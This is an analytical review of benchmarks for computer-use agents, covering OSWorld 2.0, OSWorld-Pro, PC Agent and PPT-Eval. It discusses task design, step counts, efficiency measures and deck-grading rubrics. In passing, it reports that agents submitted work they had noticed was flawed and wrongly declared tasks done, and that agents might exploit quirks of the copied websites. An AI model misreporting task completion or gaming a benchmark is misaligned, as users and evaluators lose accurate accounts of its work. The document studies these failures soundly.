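The figure for *OSWorld 2.0* depends partly on whether it includes programs that agents chose to open. Nine tasks require the code editor VS Code, for example, but agents also opened it in other tasks to write scripts. Based on the instructions and starting files alone, 64.8% of tasks need at least two programs or services. Including the ones agents added raises the share to 75.9%. The paper also counts every self-hosted website as a separate service, so an inbox and a bank account in two tabs of the same browser count as two. It groups occasional browsing on the open web under Chrome, so the Transformer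 deck would involve two programs no matter how many websites the agent visited to find its picture.

Wang and colleagues label each OSWorld-Pro subgoal with the application it needs. The quarterly review uses LibreOffice's spreadsheet, word processor and presentation program. These belong to the same suite and have similar menus, so moving between them is probably easier than moving between a bank's website and an expense system. The average of 3.45 is also high by design, because the team selected 109 of the 305 tasks for requiring at least four applications.

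These averages reflect the need to operate several interfaces. They indicate less about how much information an agent must carry, and don't show whether its sources agree. *OSWorld 2.0* separately labels 46 of its 108 tasks as requiring the agent to compare facts from independent sources, and 39 as containing outdated, contradictory or distracting information.

### Live websites and copies

A deck that uses material from the web also depends on pages that benchmark designers don't control. The search results for the Transformer picture could change from day to day, so two agents might face different choices.

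Graders can also break when a website changes. Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task in which the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend on TripAdvisor. The grader looks for certain elements at exact positions in the page's code. If TripAdvisor rearranged the page, an agent could find the right hotel and still fail. OSWorld's other web tasks are less fragile, though many still need a particular web address to keep working.

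OSWorld 2.0 uses its imitation websites instead. Before each attempt, the benchmark's software loads them with prepared records, such as emails and bank transactions. After the attempt, the grader reads the records to see what the agent changed. Every agent starts with the same inbox, and no website blocks it for looking like a bot. Most of the copies have invented names, such as MailHub for Gmail, so that an agent that closes a tab is less likely to open the real site by mistake.

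Hosting the sites also lets the designers change a task partway through by sending new messages, as they do in ten tasks. Making the same change for every agent would be difficult on a live service.

The paper warns that agents may eventually learn to exploit features peculiar to the copies. Agents can also still search and browse the live web, so a task like the Transformer deck, which needs an image search that the copies can't replace, would remain partly unpredictable.

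### An expense claim

OSWorld 2.0's expense-claim task involves all three demands. The user attended NeurIPS, an AI conference, gave a talk at Stanford University, and wants to be reimbursed. The task starts with the university's reimbursement guide open in a word processor and the inbox, bank account and expense system open in browser tabs.

Each source supplies something the others lack:

1. The guide gives the account code for each kind of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare.
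2. The inbox has the receipts. One for a four-night stay lists $1,846.00 for the room, $260.61 for service and $247.38 for taxes before the total of $2,353.99. The agent has to enter the total.
3. The bank account shows what the user actually paid, so the agent can check the receipts against it.
4. An old expense report contains the user's employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else.

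The employee number is an example of what the paper calls implicit state, information that the task requires but the instruction doesn't provide. Here the user hints at it by mentioning that a previous report has their personal details. An email may also arrive during the task and change the claim.

In one recorded run, the agent read the account codes at step 9 and began filling in the new report at step 290. In between, it went through receipts, bank transactions and the old report, and wrote a script to assemble the attachments. It submitted a claim with five expense lines and earned a partial score of 0.76, losing credit over the location for a daily allowance and some images missing from the attachments. The agent operated every program successfully but had trouble preserving details from one program to the next.

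### Which demands defeat agents

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that agents are weakest at recovering and maintaining information they can't currently see. It groups four difficulties under this weakness: finding unstated information, tracking many items, resolving conflicts and responding to changes during the task.

The benchmark's scores support this conclusion only modestly. On tasks that require comparing several sources, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 averaged partial scores of 52.9% and 52.4%, slightly above their overall averages of about 49%. GPT-5.5 also scored above its average on tasks with conflicting information. Both models fully completed three of the ten tasks that change partway through, a larger share than on the whole benchmark. Ten tasks are too few to show that such changes make no difference. Still, if these demands were the main obstacle, we would expect lower scores. Both models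 did worse on tasks that involve following a tutorial, where Opus scored 43.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 37.5%.

The paper relies more on an analysis of individual runs, which records whether the agent overcame each difficulty, failed because of it or never properly faced it. This distinction is useful because an agent can fail a task long before it reaches the conflicting message, and a low score would then wrongly suggest that the conflict caused the failure. The analysis depends on judgements about causes, however, so it complements the scores but can't replace them.

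The purchase-order task, in which the agent fills in a spreadsheet while chat messages change the rules, shows more clearly what goes wrong. Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet's structure but missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase. MiniMax M3, a weaker model, missed the same approval. GPT-5.5 edited the file directly and overwrote a row it should have kept.

Agents can sometimes handle a conflict if they meet it at the right moment. In a visa task, the programme costs $18,000 but the user's financial certificate shows only $12,000. Opus noticed the shortfall, asked the user for another certificate and checked the new one before submitting the application. Weaker agents submitted incomplete applications without asking. Agents may find a mismatch in a document they are already reading easier to handle than a message that arrives in another program, but the two tasks differ in too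 many other ways to establish this.

Agents still recovered poorly from mistakes, a problem that had limited PC Agent in 2024. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that every agent it analysed spent less than 7% of its activity on recovery and repair. The agents probably missed some of their mistakes, but in other cases they noticed that something was wrong and submitted the work anyway.

### Switching programs or just working longer?

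Tasks that involve more programs also tend to take longer, so a low score on them might have little to do with switching between programs. A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake or forget a detail, even if all the work is in PowerPoint.

GPT-5.5 did worse on longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, completing 24% of those that would take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that would take more than 163 minutes. The paper doesn't break down success by the number of programs, so switching between them could explain some of this difference. But a task can be hard without much switching. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reconstructing a metal bracket in the design program FreeCAD, with some use of a terminal, earned a partial score of only 0.35, less than half the score of the expense-claim run.

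OSWorld-Pro comes closer to a direct comparison. It has one category of tasks with less common applications and another of tasks that require four or more applications. These are the results for five of the 14 models, given as the share of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal:

| Model | Less common applications | Four or more applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.2% | 70.6% |
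| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.1% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 32.5% | 11.0% |

Twelve of the 14 models did worse on the tasks with four or more applications, though two of them dropped by less than half a percentage point. Each category has only a little over 100 tasks, so a difference of five points could easily be due to chance. All six models with downloadable weights, including both Qwen models, did worse, by 3 to 22 points. Using many programs may therefore be an obstacle for weaker agents and a smaller one, or none, for the strongest.

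Even that conclusion is tentative, because the two categories contain different tasks. Unfamiliar programs add a separate source of difficulty to the first category, and the tasks may also differ in length. A better experiment would use two versions of the same task. In one version of the Transformer deck, the picture could be on a website. In the other, it could be on a spare slide at the end of the deck, with enough extra editing to make both versions equally long. Any remaining difference in success would be a much better measure of the difficulty added by leaving PowerPoint and coming back.

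## How are actions per task counted and compared?

Making a deck takes a lot of clicking and typing. *PC Agent* reports that its recordings of people average far more actions per task than existing datasets. The recordings fall into two groups, and the paper measures their length in events, each of which is one action stored with its screenshot:

| Recordings | Number | Average events | Total events |
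|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form use of Chrome and PowerPoint | 58 | 29 | 1,682 |
| Guided presentation-making | 75 | 50 | 3,750 |
| Both groups | 133 | 40.8 | 5,432 |

The totals and the combined average of 40.8 are calculated from the paper's group figures. Because those figures are rounded, the exact average could be from 40.3 to 41.3.

The paper also describes the free-form recordings as 30% of the dataset and the guided ones as 70%. These percentages probably refer to events, which split 31% to 69%, because the recordings themselves split 44% to 56%. The difference matters for calculating the overall average, because weighting 29 and 50 by 30% and 70% gives 43.7.

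PC Agent's recordings are long by either figure. *GUI Odyssey* (Lu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) lists seven earlier datasets of phone and web use, which average about 4 to 7.5 steps. Its own dataset, in which people move between several phone apps, averages 15.4. *Compress to Focus* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 5.5 for AndroidControl, another phone dataset. PC Agent's average is more than two and a half times GUI Odyssey's and more than five times Mind2Web's. But it comes from only 133 recordings, against 7,735 in GUI Odyssey, and long tasks are easier to collect when the dataset is small.

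OSWorld has been measured in more than one way. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026), in *OSWorld-Human*, worked out the fewest actions a person would need for each task, while other studies count the steps that agents actually took. Putting all these figures in one table shows how little they have in common:

| Dataset or benchmark | Average per task | What the figure counts | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
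| AndroidControl | 5.5 | Steps in phone demonstrations | Song and colleagues |
| Android in the Wild | 6.5 | Steps in phone demonstrations | Lu and colleagues |
| Mind2Web | 7.3 | Steps in web demonstrations | Lu and colleagues |
| GUI Odyssey | 15.4 | Steps in demonstrations across phone apps | Lu and colleagues |
| PC Agent | 40.8 | Events in desktop recordings, with key presses merged | Calculated from *PC Agent* |
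| OSWorld | 2.8 to 13.2, depending on the application | Actions on the shortest route found by a person | Abhyankar and colleagues |
| OSWorld | About 30 | Steps in agents' attempts | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 318.4 | Tool calls in Claude Opus 4.7's attempts | *OSWorld 2.0* |

The average for a single dataset can change by about a quarter depending on which recordings a researcher keeps. Android in the Wild averages 6.5 actions per task across all 715,142 recordings, but Song and colleagues give 8.1 for a version with 2,939 tasks, and a filtered version called AITZ averages 7.5. The choice matters because, as Lu and colleagues note, the full dataset contains a lot of repetition and many screenshots that don't match their instructions.

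### What counts as one action

Because PC Tracker merges key presses, typing a 100-character sentence counts as one action in PC Agent's recordings. A drag counts as two actions, pressing the mouse button and moving the pointer. Later processing removes repeated waits, stray clicks and the Ctrl presses that begin keyboard shortcuts. The paper doesn't specify whether its averages were calculated before or after this clean-up, so the average of 40.8 may include some of these events.

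In *OSWorld 2.0*, clicks make up 27.4% of agents' actions, terminal commands 24.7%, keyboard shortcuts 14.0% and waiting 13.9%. A terminal command and a click each count as one action, but the command can do much more. In the expense-claim task, a single script assembled all three attachments, which would probably take a person dozens of clicks.

Some actions don't need a fresh look at the screen, which also complicates counting. To add up a column in a spreadsheet, a person clicks a cell, types a formula and fills in the cells below, all from the same view. Abhyankar and colleagues therefore counted each OSWorld task twice, once by single actions and once by groups of actions that can follow from one screenshot. The average for LibreOffice's spreadsheet program falls from 13.2 actions to 4.5 groups. For Impress, the presentation program, it falls from 7.8 to 4.0. Grouping lowers the average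 less in a web browser, from 5.8 to 4.3, because a click there often opens a new page that the user has to look at before going on.

Some agents can group their actions too. *OSWorld 2.0* tested two Claude models with and without permission to make several tool calls in one step, where a tool call is one request to run an operation. GPT-5.5 always had this option:

| Model | Tool calls allowed per step | Tool calls per task | Steps per task |
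|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 318.4 | 318.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 597.1 | 160.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 190.5 | 190.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 481.8 | 103 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 149.8 | 95.2 |

With batching, Opus 4.7 made nearly twice as many tool calls in half as many steps, so whether batching appears more efficient depends on which of the two is counted. The step count is the better guide to delay, since each step requires a screenshot and a response from the model. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which timed agents on identical virtual machines, found that limiting GPT-6 Astra to one action per response left its OSWorld score at 91.6% but raised its average time from 127 to 183 seconds.

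GPT-5.5's tool calls aren't quite comparable with Claude's. Claude clicks and types through a ready-made tool, while GPT-5.5 writes its actions as code, so one of its calls can contain many clicks.

The batching results also help explain why *OSWorld 2.0* gives different figures for the length of its tasks. It gives 318 tool calls per task in the abstract, more than 300 steps in the introduction, and more than 250 steps "under our strongest evaluation setting" in the description of the tasks. The 318 figure comes from Opus 4.7 making one call per step. The strongest setting in the results is Opus 4.8 with batching, which averaged only 103 steps. The closest match for 250 is Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 253.3 steps, but Sonnet scored well below both Opus models.

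The abstract also describes the 318 calls as required by the tasks. Opus 4.8 used 190.5 calls under the same one-call rule and completed more tasks, so the 318 figure better describes how Opus 4.7 worked than what the tasks require.

### The shortest route and the route taken

Two computer science graduate students went through all 369 tasks to find the shortest routes for *OSWorld-Human*. Many tasks came with a link to a forum answer or tutorial, and the students translated its advice into OSWorld's actions. For the others, they worked out a route themselves. They used keyboard shortcuts but mostly avoided scripts, which an ordinary user wouldn't know how to write. Each checked the other's routes, and they then carried out the actions in the virtual machine to confirm that the result passed the grader.

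In OSWorld, the average number of actions a task needs ranges from 2.8 in the image editor GIMP to 13.2 in the spreadsheet program, and the median of the nine applications' averages is 5.8. Agents take about 30 steps per attempt on average, roughly five times as many. Both figures accurately describe OSWorld, but a comparison with another benchmark could come out very differently depending on which one the researcher uses.

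Demonstrations usually fall between these two. The people who recorded GUI Odyssey practised on ten tasks first and were told to avoid clicks that didn't serve the task. For *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of small interactions with web pages such as setting a slider, one person did every task twice, and the researchers kept the shorter attempt. PC Agent's designers wanted their recordings to include exploration and correction because they hoped the agent would learn from both. A recording that includes wrong steps will be longer than a recording of the same task that leaves them out.

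The number of steps an agent takes depends on the kind of input it receives as well as on the task. Abhyankar and colleagues tested Agent S2, a leading open agent of 2025, on one task from each of nine applications. With screenshots alone, it took 161 steps in total. With screenshots and an accessibility tree, which lists everything on the screen as text, it took 216. When the elements in the screenshot were also marked with numbers, it took 136. The Impress task took 32 steps with screenshots alone and 50 in each of the other two settings. One attempt per setting is too few to establish which kind of input is best, but the results show how much the step count can vary.

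The computer's speed also affects how many actions an agent takes. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection between agent and desktop, which cut the time spent processing actions and screenshots from 12.68 seconds per task to 0.34. With the faster connection, GPT-6 Astra took more steps, and its total time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. Screenshots were arriving before the programs had finished responding to its actions. In one case, the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and had to request another screenshot 5.8 seconds later.

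A comparison of two benchmarks is more informative when the same agent attempts both. *OSWorld 2.0* compares Opus 4.7's 318.4 steps on its own tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6's 45.8 on MyPCBench, a test built around one person's files and accounts. The paper argues that the stronger model should have needed fewer steps, so the longer attempts must come from longer tasks. It also reports a more direct comparison: Sonnet averaged 253.3 steps on OSWorld 2.0, more than five times its MyPCBench figure, although different step budgets could account for part of the gap.

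### What step budgets hide

An attempt cut off by the step limit still counts towards the average, however much work remained. Abhyankar and colleagues' test of Agent S2 capped attempts at 50 steps, so the two Impress attempts that reached 50 might otherwise have gone on for much longer. The first OSWorld experiments allowed only 15 steps, so no attempt could have come near the average of 30 that later studies report.

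OSWorld 2.0's main results allow 500 steps per task. GPT-5.5 labeled the recorded attempts, and people checked the labels. According to these labels, running out of steps or time substantially limited Opus 4.7 on 26 of the 108 tasks, MiniMax M3 on 34 and GPT-5.5 on only one. Without those limits, Opus 4.7 and MiniMax M3 would have averaged more actions per task, while GPT-5.5's average would hardly have changed. Giving up early can also lower an agent's average. By the same labels, GPT-5.5 stopped too soon, or wrongly declared the task done, on 90 tasks.

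Human time and agent steps grow at different rates, partly because of budgets. Between OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, the median time a person needs for a task rose about 48-fold, from two minutes to 1.6 hours, while agents' average number of steps rose only about tenfold, from 30 to 318. Comparing a median with an average also contributes to the mismatch.

Wasted steps in the older figure probably explain a good part of the rest. On the original OSWorld, a person needs about six actions and two minutes per task. At that pace, 1.6 hours of work would take roughly 290 actions, close to Opus 4.7's 318 tool calls. Agents took 30 steps on the original tasks, already five times as many as needed, so their count rose by a smaller factor than the human working time did. This estimate is rough because people may work at a different pace on long tasks, and agents replace some of the clicking with scripts.

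### Measuring wasted steps

Abhyankar and colleagues report that the leading agents of 2025 took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. The figures come from a measure they call the Weighted Efficiency Score:

$$\text{WES} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,\frac{h_t}{a_t}\right)\left(1-\frac{\bar{f}}{S}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $r_t$ is 1 if the agent completed task $t$ and 0 if it failed, $h_t$ is the number of steps on the human route, and $a_t$ is the number the agent took. An agent that completes a task in twice as many steps as the human route gets half a point for that task. The second bracket penalizes long failed attempts, where $\bar{f}$ is the average number of steps on failed tasks and $S$ is the step budget.

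Agent S2 running on Gemini 2.5 completed 41.4% of OSWorld tasks. Its efficiency score was 15.6% measured against single human actions and 9.6% against groups of human actions. Dividing 41.4 by these scores gives 2.7 and 4.3, which describe one agent under two ways of counting human steps, not a range across agents. The same division for Agent S2 running on Claude 3.7 gives 5.2 and 7.8.

The division also doesn't isolate extra steps, because the score includes the penalty for failures. Suppose an agent completes 41.4% of tasks by the shortest route and spends half its budget on each failure. Its score would be 20.7%, and dividing would suggest that it took twice as many steps as necessary, although it took no extra steps on the tasks it completed. The penalty also depends on the budget. An agent whose failures each take 50 steps scores zero if its limit is 50, but keeps half its points if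 the limit is 100.

The evidence that these agents wasted a lot of effort is strong even without the ratio. Abhyankar and colleagues examined attempts by GTA1, another open agent, which drafts several plans at each step and has a model choose one. One task was to make Bing the browser's default search engine. GTA1 correctly planned to click the list of search engines, but the model that locates click targets kept choosing a point near the browser's tabs. The agent repeated this mistake between steps 23 and 41, which took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. It spent 72 of its 100 steps in loops and never finished the task. In GTA1's failed attempts of more than 50 steps, loops like these made up 66% of the steps.

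A step near the end of an attempt could also take three times as long as one at the start, because both agents in the study sent the model their whole, growing history at every step. An attempt with twice as many steps would therefore take more than twice as long.

Guan and colleagues report the share of tasks an agent completes within the number of steps a person took, which is easier to interpret. Working from screenshots alone, Gemini 3 Flash completed 85.4% of their tasks, but only 65.0% within the human step count. With a more powerful browser toolkit, it completed 95.2%, but only 56.1% within the human step count. One step in that toolkit can contain up to four actions, so counting individual actions would probably have made the agent look even less efficient.

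Agents can waste fewer steps by thinking more before each one. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 50 OSWorld tasks at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text the model produces before it acts. Going from low to medium effort cut the average attempt from 56.0 steps to 32.5 and raised the average score from 33.6% to 57.6%. The model produced more than twice as much text, yet finished in 268 seconds instead of 492. At low effort it had often repeated actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations instead of typing it. Going from medium to high effort raised the average score by only two more points.

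The best agents of 2026 seem to waste far fewer actions. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra finished the same 50 tasks in an average of 5.9 batches of actions. The most comparable human figures are the grouped ones from *OSWorld-Human*, which average between 2.0 and 4.5 depending on the application. Those figures exclude tasks that involve several applications, which are probably longer, so the real gap between Astra and humans may be smaller.

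### Do more actions make a test harder?

The simplest argument that tasks with more actions are harder to complete is that each action is a separate chance to fail. If an agent gets each action right with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the task, then its chance of completing $n$ actions is $p^n$. Guan and colleagues use this reasoning to point out that an agent that handles each element of a web page correctly 80% of the time would handle all of five elements correctly only about 33% of the time.

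For an agent that is right 99% of the time, the lengths discussed above give very different results. The last column supposes that the agent also notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes:

| Number of actions | Where the number comes from | Chance of success | With 90% of mistakes repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A typical shortest route in OSWorld | 94% | 99% |
| 41 | PC Agent's average recording | 66% | 96% |
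| 318 | Opus 4.7's average attempt in OSWorld 2.0 | 4% | 73% |

Repairs make a large difference on long tasks. If two agents misclick equally often but only one checks its work, they could score about the same on OSWorld and very differently on OSWorld 2.0.

The simple formula fits the gap between the two OSWorld benchmarks surprisingly well. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the leading agents complete 79% to 83% of the original tasks. If those attempts take 30 steps, the agents get each step right a little over 99% of the time. At the same reliability, they would complete between 8% and 14% of tasks that take 318 steps, and Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% on *OSWorld 2.0*.

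Within OSWorld 2.0, the formula does much worse. These are the shares of tasks completed, grouped by how long a person would need:

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
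| 163–360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tasks in the 90–137 minute group are at least twice as long as those in the shortest group. If the number of actions grows in proportion to time, doubling it should square the success rate, which would take GPT-5.5 from 24% to less than 6%, but it completed 16.7%. Success drops sharply in the longest groups, but the samples are small. An agent with a true success rate of 5% would complete none of 17 tasks about 42% of the time, so the zeros in the last row don't establish that success rates fall to zero at 163 minutes. Longer tasks are clearly harder overall, but success doesn't decline at the steady rate the formula describes.

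One problem is that $n$ should be the number of actions that have to go right, whereas the count of 318 includes pauses, checks and repeated attempts. An agent that tries a button three times before it works adds two actions to the count without adding another chance to fail the task.

Mistakes also tend to cluster. If an agent made no mistakes on 99 of 100 equally long tasks and got every action wrong on the other, it would get 99% of its actions right. Its success rate would also be 99%, whether the tasks took 6 actions or 318. Real agents are somewhere between this extreme and making each mistake independently. GTA1's loop on the Bing task was one failure to find the right spot on the screen, repeated many times, so counting each misplaced click as an independent error would be misleading. In *ComponentBench*, more than half of the analysed failed attempts ended in a loop of repeated actions.

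The kind of action can matter more than the number, so an office task with one awkward drag could easily be harder for an agent than one with ten ordinary clicks. Guan and colleagues found nine types of web element that a person can operate in one or two steps but that agents handled correctly less than 60% of the time. Agents successfully resized table columns only 24.4% of the time and moved the divider between two panes 38.3% of the time. Of the seven features the researchers used to rate difficulty, the precision a task required best predicted failure.

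*OSWorld 2.0* found something similar in longer tasks. It defines a task as hard for agents if their average partial score is below 0.3. By that definition, 76.3% of tasks that would take a person more than two hours were hard, as were 44.4% of those that would take less than half an hour. Only 11.1% of the short tasks were easy. The percentages for the short tasks must come from 9 or 18 tasks, so they are imprecise, but the paper gives a plausible reason why tasks that are quick for people can be hard for agents. In one booking task, an advertisement drifts across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but by the time an agent has studied its screenshot and clicked, the close button has moved.

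The paper contrasts this with research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that agents' success on software tasks depends mainly on how long the work takes a person. In OSWorld 2.0, tasks that took people longer also tended to take agents more steps, but human time was a less reliable predictor of whether the agent would succeed.

Repetition can make a task long without making it much more complicated. In PC Agent's poster test, each of the 20 posters took about 20 correct steps, so the batch needed around 400, more than Opus 4.7 averaged per attempt in OSWorld 2.0. But a mistake on one poster didn't affect the next, and the agent produced 11 that met the requirements. If the test had been scored as a single task that required all 20 to be right, an agent that completes 55% of posters would have had less than one chance in 100,000 of passing, even though the number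 of actions would be the same.

*OSWorld 2.0* excludes tasks that are difficult only because they are repetitive or string together unrelated jobs. Repetitive work is common in offices, though, and another 2026 benchmark, OS-Marathon, is devoted to it. Such work can also be hard when the items differ slightly. An agent may process most of the rows in a spreadsheet correctly and then forget an exception it read about at the start. *OSWorld 2.0* labels 43 tasks as requiring the agent to keep track of many items. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had average partial scores of 52.5% and 50.6% on these tasks, slightly above their overall averages, so long lists of items don't seem to be a special weakness of either model.

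## How is a finished deck scored?

Suppose an agent has to add the purple "Proc 3" box from PPT-Eval to a slide. The box could be slightly wider than its neighbours or slightly further to the right and still be acceptable, so a grader can't just compare the agent's file with one correct file. It has to judge whether the box looks right on the slide, which is partly a matter of taste. It also has to check for unintended changes, such as a caption deleted from the next slide.

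Researchers grade decks with four main methods, often in combination. A rubric is a list or tree of criteria that a grader checks one by one. A model judge is a language or vision model used as a grader.

| Method | What it detects well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checks of the file | Precise settings, including animations that a picture of the slide doesn't show | Poor appearance, and good solutions that nobody anticipated |
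| Human judgment | Whether a deck makes sense and suits its purpose | Small unrequested changes in a long deck |
| Rubric with partial credit | How much of a task the agent finished | Anything that has no criterion |
| Model judge | The meaning of text and obvious visual features, even when many answers are right | Subtle design flaws |

### Marking a deck like an exam

China's National Computer Rank Examination tests people's office skills with practical tasks that software can mark. *Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns 200 of these tasks into a benchmark for AI models. It has 7,118 criteria, including 2,550 for its 69 PowerPoint tasks. For each criterion, a program checks whether one property of the finished file matches the expected value and awards points if it does. Each task is worth 100 points.

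In one PowerPoint task, the candidate prepares a deck about a heat warning. The instructions specify the theme, the layout of each new slide, a table's style and font size, and the transition between slides. Of the task's 21 criteria, eight cover transitions and animations, seven cover layout and content, four cover the table, and two cover graphics and document settings.

Exact marking works here because the exam dictates nearly every choice. On the same computer setup, the same file always gets the same mark. The researchers also ran the grader on 200 answers that exam candidates had shared online. The average score was 95.5%, and 89 answers got full marks. In the low-scoring answers that the researchers inspected, every deduction matched a real mistake. This is good evidence that the grader accepts textbook solutions, but weaker evidence about unusual ones, since exam candidates learn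 the expected method.

In one of the paper's failure cases, a Word task called for a built-in footer template, but Claude Opus 4.7 built the footer by hand. It lost marks, which is defensible because the task named the template, but someone reading the printed page might not care. By the paper's rough classification, wrong details such as style names, colour values and units accounted for about 97% of the marks the Codex agent lost for reasons other than crashes. Some of these mistakes would be obvious on a slide and others invisible, but an exact check treats them alike.

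An ugly slide can also pass exact checks. The table in the heat warning deck must have 22-point text, and a font-size check would still pass if that text ran off the bottom of the slide. Damage elsewhere in the deck would probably not lower the score unless one of the criteria covered it.

Inspecting the file can reveal problems that a screenshot doesn't show. One presentation task in *OSWorld 2.0* requires the agent to follow a video tutorial on animation and 3-D rotation. GPT-5.5 identified the right techniques but inserted ready-made images instead of editable objects. The result might look fine in a screenshot, but the user couldn't change it in the way the tutorial intended.

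### Asking people

People can judge things that are hard to write down as checks, such as whether a deck suits its audience. PC Agent's designers used human evaluators partly for this reason. The drawback, apart from the cost, is that people disagree. In *PresentBench* (2026), a benchmark for creating decks, people ranked the decks five systems made for the same assignment. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.664, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Because the rankings differed, no automatic grader could match all of them.

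*ReDeck* (2026), a paper on turning documents into slides, had three people with design experience compare its decks with those of a rival system. For each pair, they chose which deck presented the source paper better and which was more faithful to it. It makes sense to ask these separately because an attractive deck can still be inaccurate. The majority preferred ReDeck's presentation on 33 of 45 tasks, or 73%, with an uncertainty range of 59% to 84%. Even with three raters per pair, the study could establish that ReDeck was better at presentation, but the range is too wide to show how much better.

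People also make mistakes that software would easily catch. When Gandhi and colleagues had annotators prepare sample decks to test PPT-Eval's grader, one annotator accidentally edited the wrong slide and expected the deck to get a perfect score.

### PPT-Eval's rubric

Each PPT-Eval task has its own rubric, arranged as a tree with the whole task at the top, broad criteria below it, and specific checks below those. Each check returns a score from 0 to 1 and a short explanation. The grader uses only the original file, the modified file and pictures of their slides.

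Ordinary code runs some of the checks. If the task is to rotate a picture 45 degrees clockwise, the code reads the picture's angle and accepts anything within two degrees of the target. Other code compares the deck before and after the edit and lists the slides, animations and transitions that changed. A model judge handles checks that are difficult to program. For example, when the agent has to replace yellow lettering with blue highlighting, a vision model compares the slide before and after and answers whether the change was made. Yes scores 1, unclear scores 0.5 and no scores 0.

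The rubric divides criteria into critical and non-critical ones. Critical criteria are the core requirements of the task. Non-critical criteria cover secondary matters, such as consistent formatting, good appearance and leaving the rest of the deck alone. When a parent criterion has both kinds below it, Gandhi and colleagues calculate its score like this:

$$s_{\text{parent}} = \max\left\{0,\ \bar{s}_{\text{crit}} - 0.3\,(1-\bar{s}_{\text{non}})\right\}$$

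Here $\bar{s}_{\text{crit}}$ is the average of the critical scores and $\bar{s}_{\text{non}}$ the average of the non-critical ones. If the criteria below the parent are all critical or all non-critical, the parent's score is the average of their scores.

Suppose the "Proc 3" task had three critical checks: the box exists with the right label, it is purple, and it is next to the other boxes. Two non-critical checks are that the other slides are unchanged and that the new box matches its neighbours in style. An agent adds a purple box with the right label, but puts it in the wrong place and only half-matches the style. It leaves the other slides unchanged. The critical scores are 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.667. The non-critical scores are 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. The task's score is 0.667 − 0.3 × (1 − 0.75), or about 0.59.

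The design of these rubrics comes from Mind2Web 2, a benchmark for agents that search the web, but its scoring rule is stricter. If any critical check scores 0, the parent scores 0. If all the critical checks pass, the parent's score is the average of the non-critical ones. The two rules treat some attempts at the "Proc 3" task very differently:

| Attempt | Critical checks | Non-critical checks | PPT-Eval's rule | Mind2Web 2's rule | Counts as a success? |
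|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Right box, wrong place | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0.5 | 0.59 | 0 | No |
| Perfect box, but another slide damaged | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 | No |
| Perfect result | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The first row shows why PPT-Eval subtracts points for non-critical failures instead of adding points for non-critical successes. An untouched deck automatically passes the check for unwanted changes. A plain average of all five checks would therefore give an agent 0.2 for doing nothing.

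The third row is harder to defend. Damaging another slide lowers the score by only 0.15 here, and would lower it by 0.1 if there were three non-critical checks instead of two. Failing every non-critical check can't lower the score at that point in the tree by more than 0.3. If an agent wiped out a colleague's slide while adding a box, most users would want a larger deduction. The success rate handles this better, because an attempt counts as a success only if it scores exactly 1.

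The choice of 0.3 affects the partial scores but not the success rate, because an attempt with a non-critical fault would still score below 1 with any other positive number.

Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 drafted these rubrics, and six people had to fix more than 81% of the drafts. Developing the rubrics took about 150 hours, or an hour and a quarter per task. Some fixes made partial credit finer. For example, one task is to remove a red "43 year horizon" annotation from a chart, and the draft rubric gave either full credit or none. The final version checks the text and its arrow separately, so an agent that removes only one of them gets partial credit.

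### How well the rubric matches people's judgment

To test the rubrics, Gandhi and colleagues sampled 30 tasks and had their annotators make two to four versions of each finished deck. Each version was supposed to show a particular amount of progress. The team then checked whether the rubric's score fell in the expected range:

| Intended result | Expected score | Share of scores in that range |
|---|---|---|
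| No progress | 0 | 100% |
| Some progress | Above 0 but below 0.5 | 44% |
| Significant progress | At least 0.5 but below 1 | 62% |
| Perfect completion | 1 | 89% |

The rubric scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.77 with the human categories, where 1 means perfect agreement. This statistic is based on how often two rankings agree about which of two attempts is better, with an adjustment for ties. But an untouched deck is easy to distinguish from a finished one, and pairs like that raise the correlation. The rubrics did much worse at measuring how far a half-finished attempt had got.

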